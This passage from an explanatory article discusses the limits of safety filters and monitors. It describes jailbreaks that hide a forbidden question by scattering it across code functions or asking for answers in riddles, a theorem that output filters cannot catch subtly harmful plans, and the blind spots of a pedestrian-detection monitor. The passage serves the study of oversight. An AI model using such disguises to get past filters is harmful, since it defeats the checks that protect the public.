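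Simpler disguises already work on real models. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code, or had the model answer in riddles. But an attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive worse help. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other.

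Another reply is to filter the model's output, which can catch a weapon recipe in plain text however the attacker disguised the request. This works only if the harm is recognisable. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that when it isn't, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded.

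The researchers limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals. A probe has that access. It reads activations after the model has done the heavy computation, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. If the model decrypts a harmful request, the activations presumably contain some trace of it, though no theorem guarantees that a small probe will detect it. The result therefore applies more directly to a cascade that begins with a small text classifier than to one that begins with a probe.

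### Hazards that the rule leaves out

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) examined both what their runtime monitor caught and what it missed. Their system, FAME, watches a neural network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. Before deployment, engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns the rule into a monitor. The pedestrian monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much processor time as the network.

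The rule covered anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While such an object remained there, the network's confidence had to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 percent of video frames. In one simulated scene, low sun blinded the camera and the network failed to detect a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the network's detections without leaving the area.

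The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. The researchers made another 100 scenes difficult with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, or 93.5 percent.

In both missed cases, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor worked as designed, but its rule applied only to objects that the network labelled as pedestrians, so it did not cover the mislabelled person. The rule would presumably also miss a pedestrian whom the network never detected.

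The test included only 31 failures, so the true detection rate in such scenes could be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. A larger test would narrow this range but would not make the figure much more informative, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the network's output broke the safety requirement, which is also what the monitor tests. The monitor was therefore almost certain to catch those failures, and the 93.5 percent mostly reflects how much of the danger the rule covered.

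Yang and Wang propose to close the gap with a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in the simulator because the software has the correct label for each object. A car on the road doesn't have those labels, so it would need a second source of information, such as a heat-sensing camera, and engineers would have to find out which pedestrians that camera misses.
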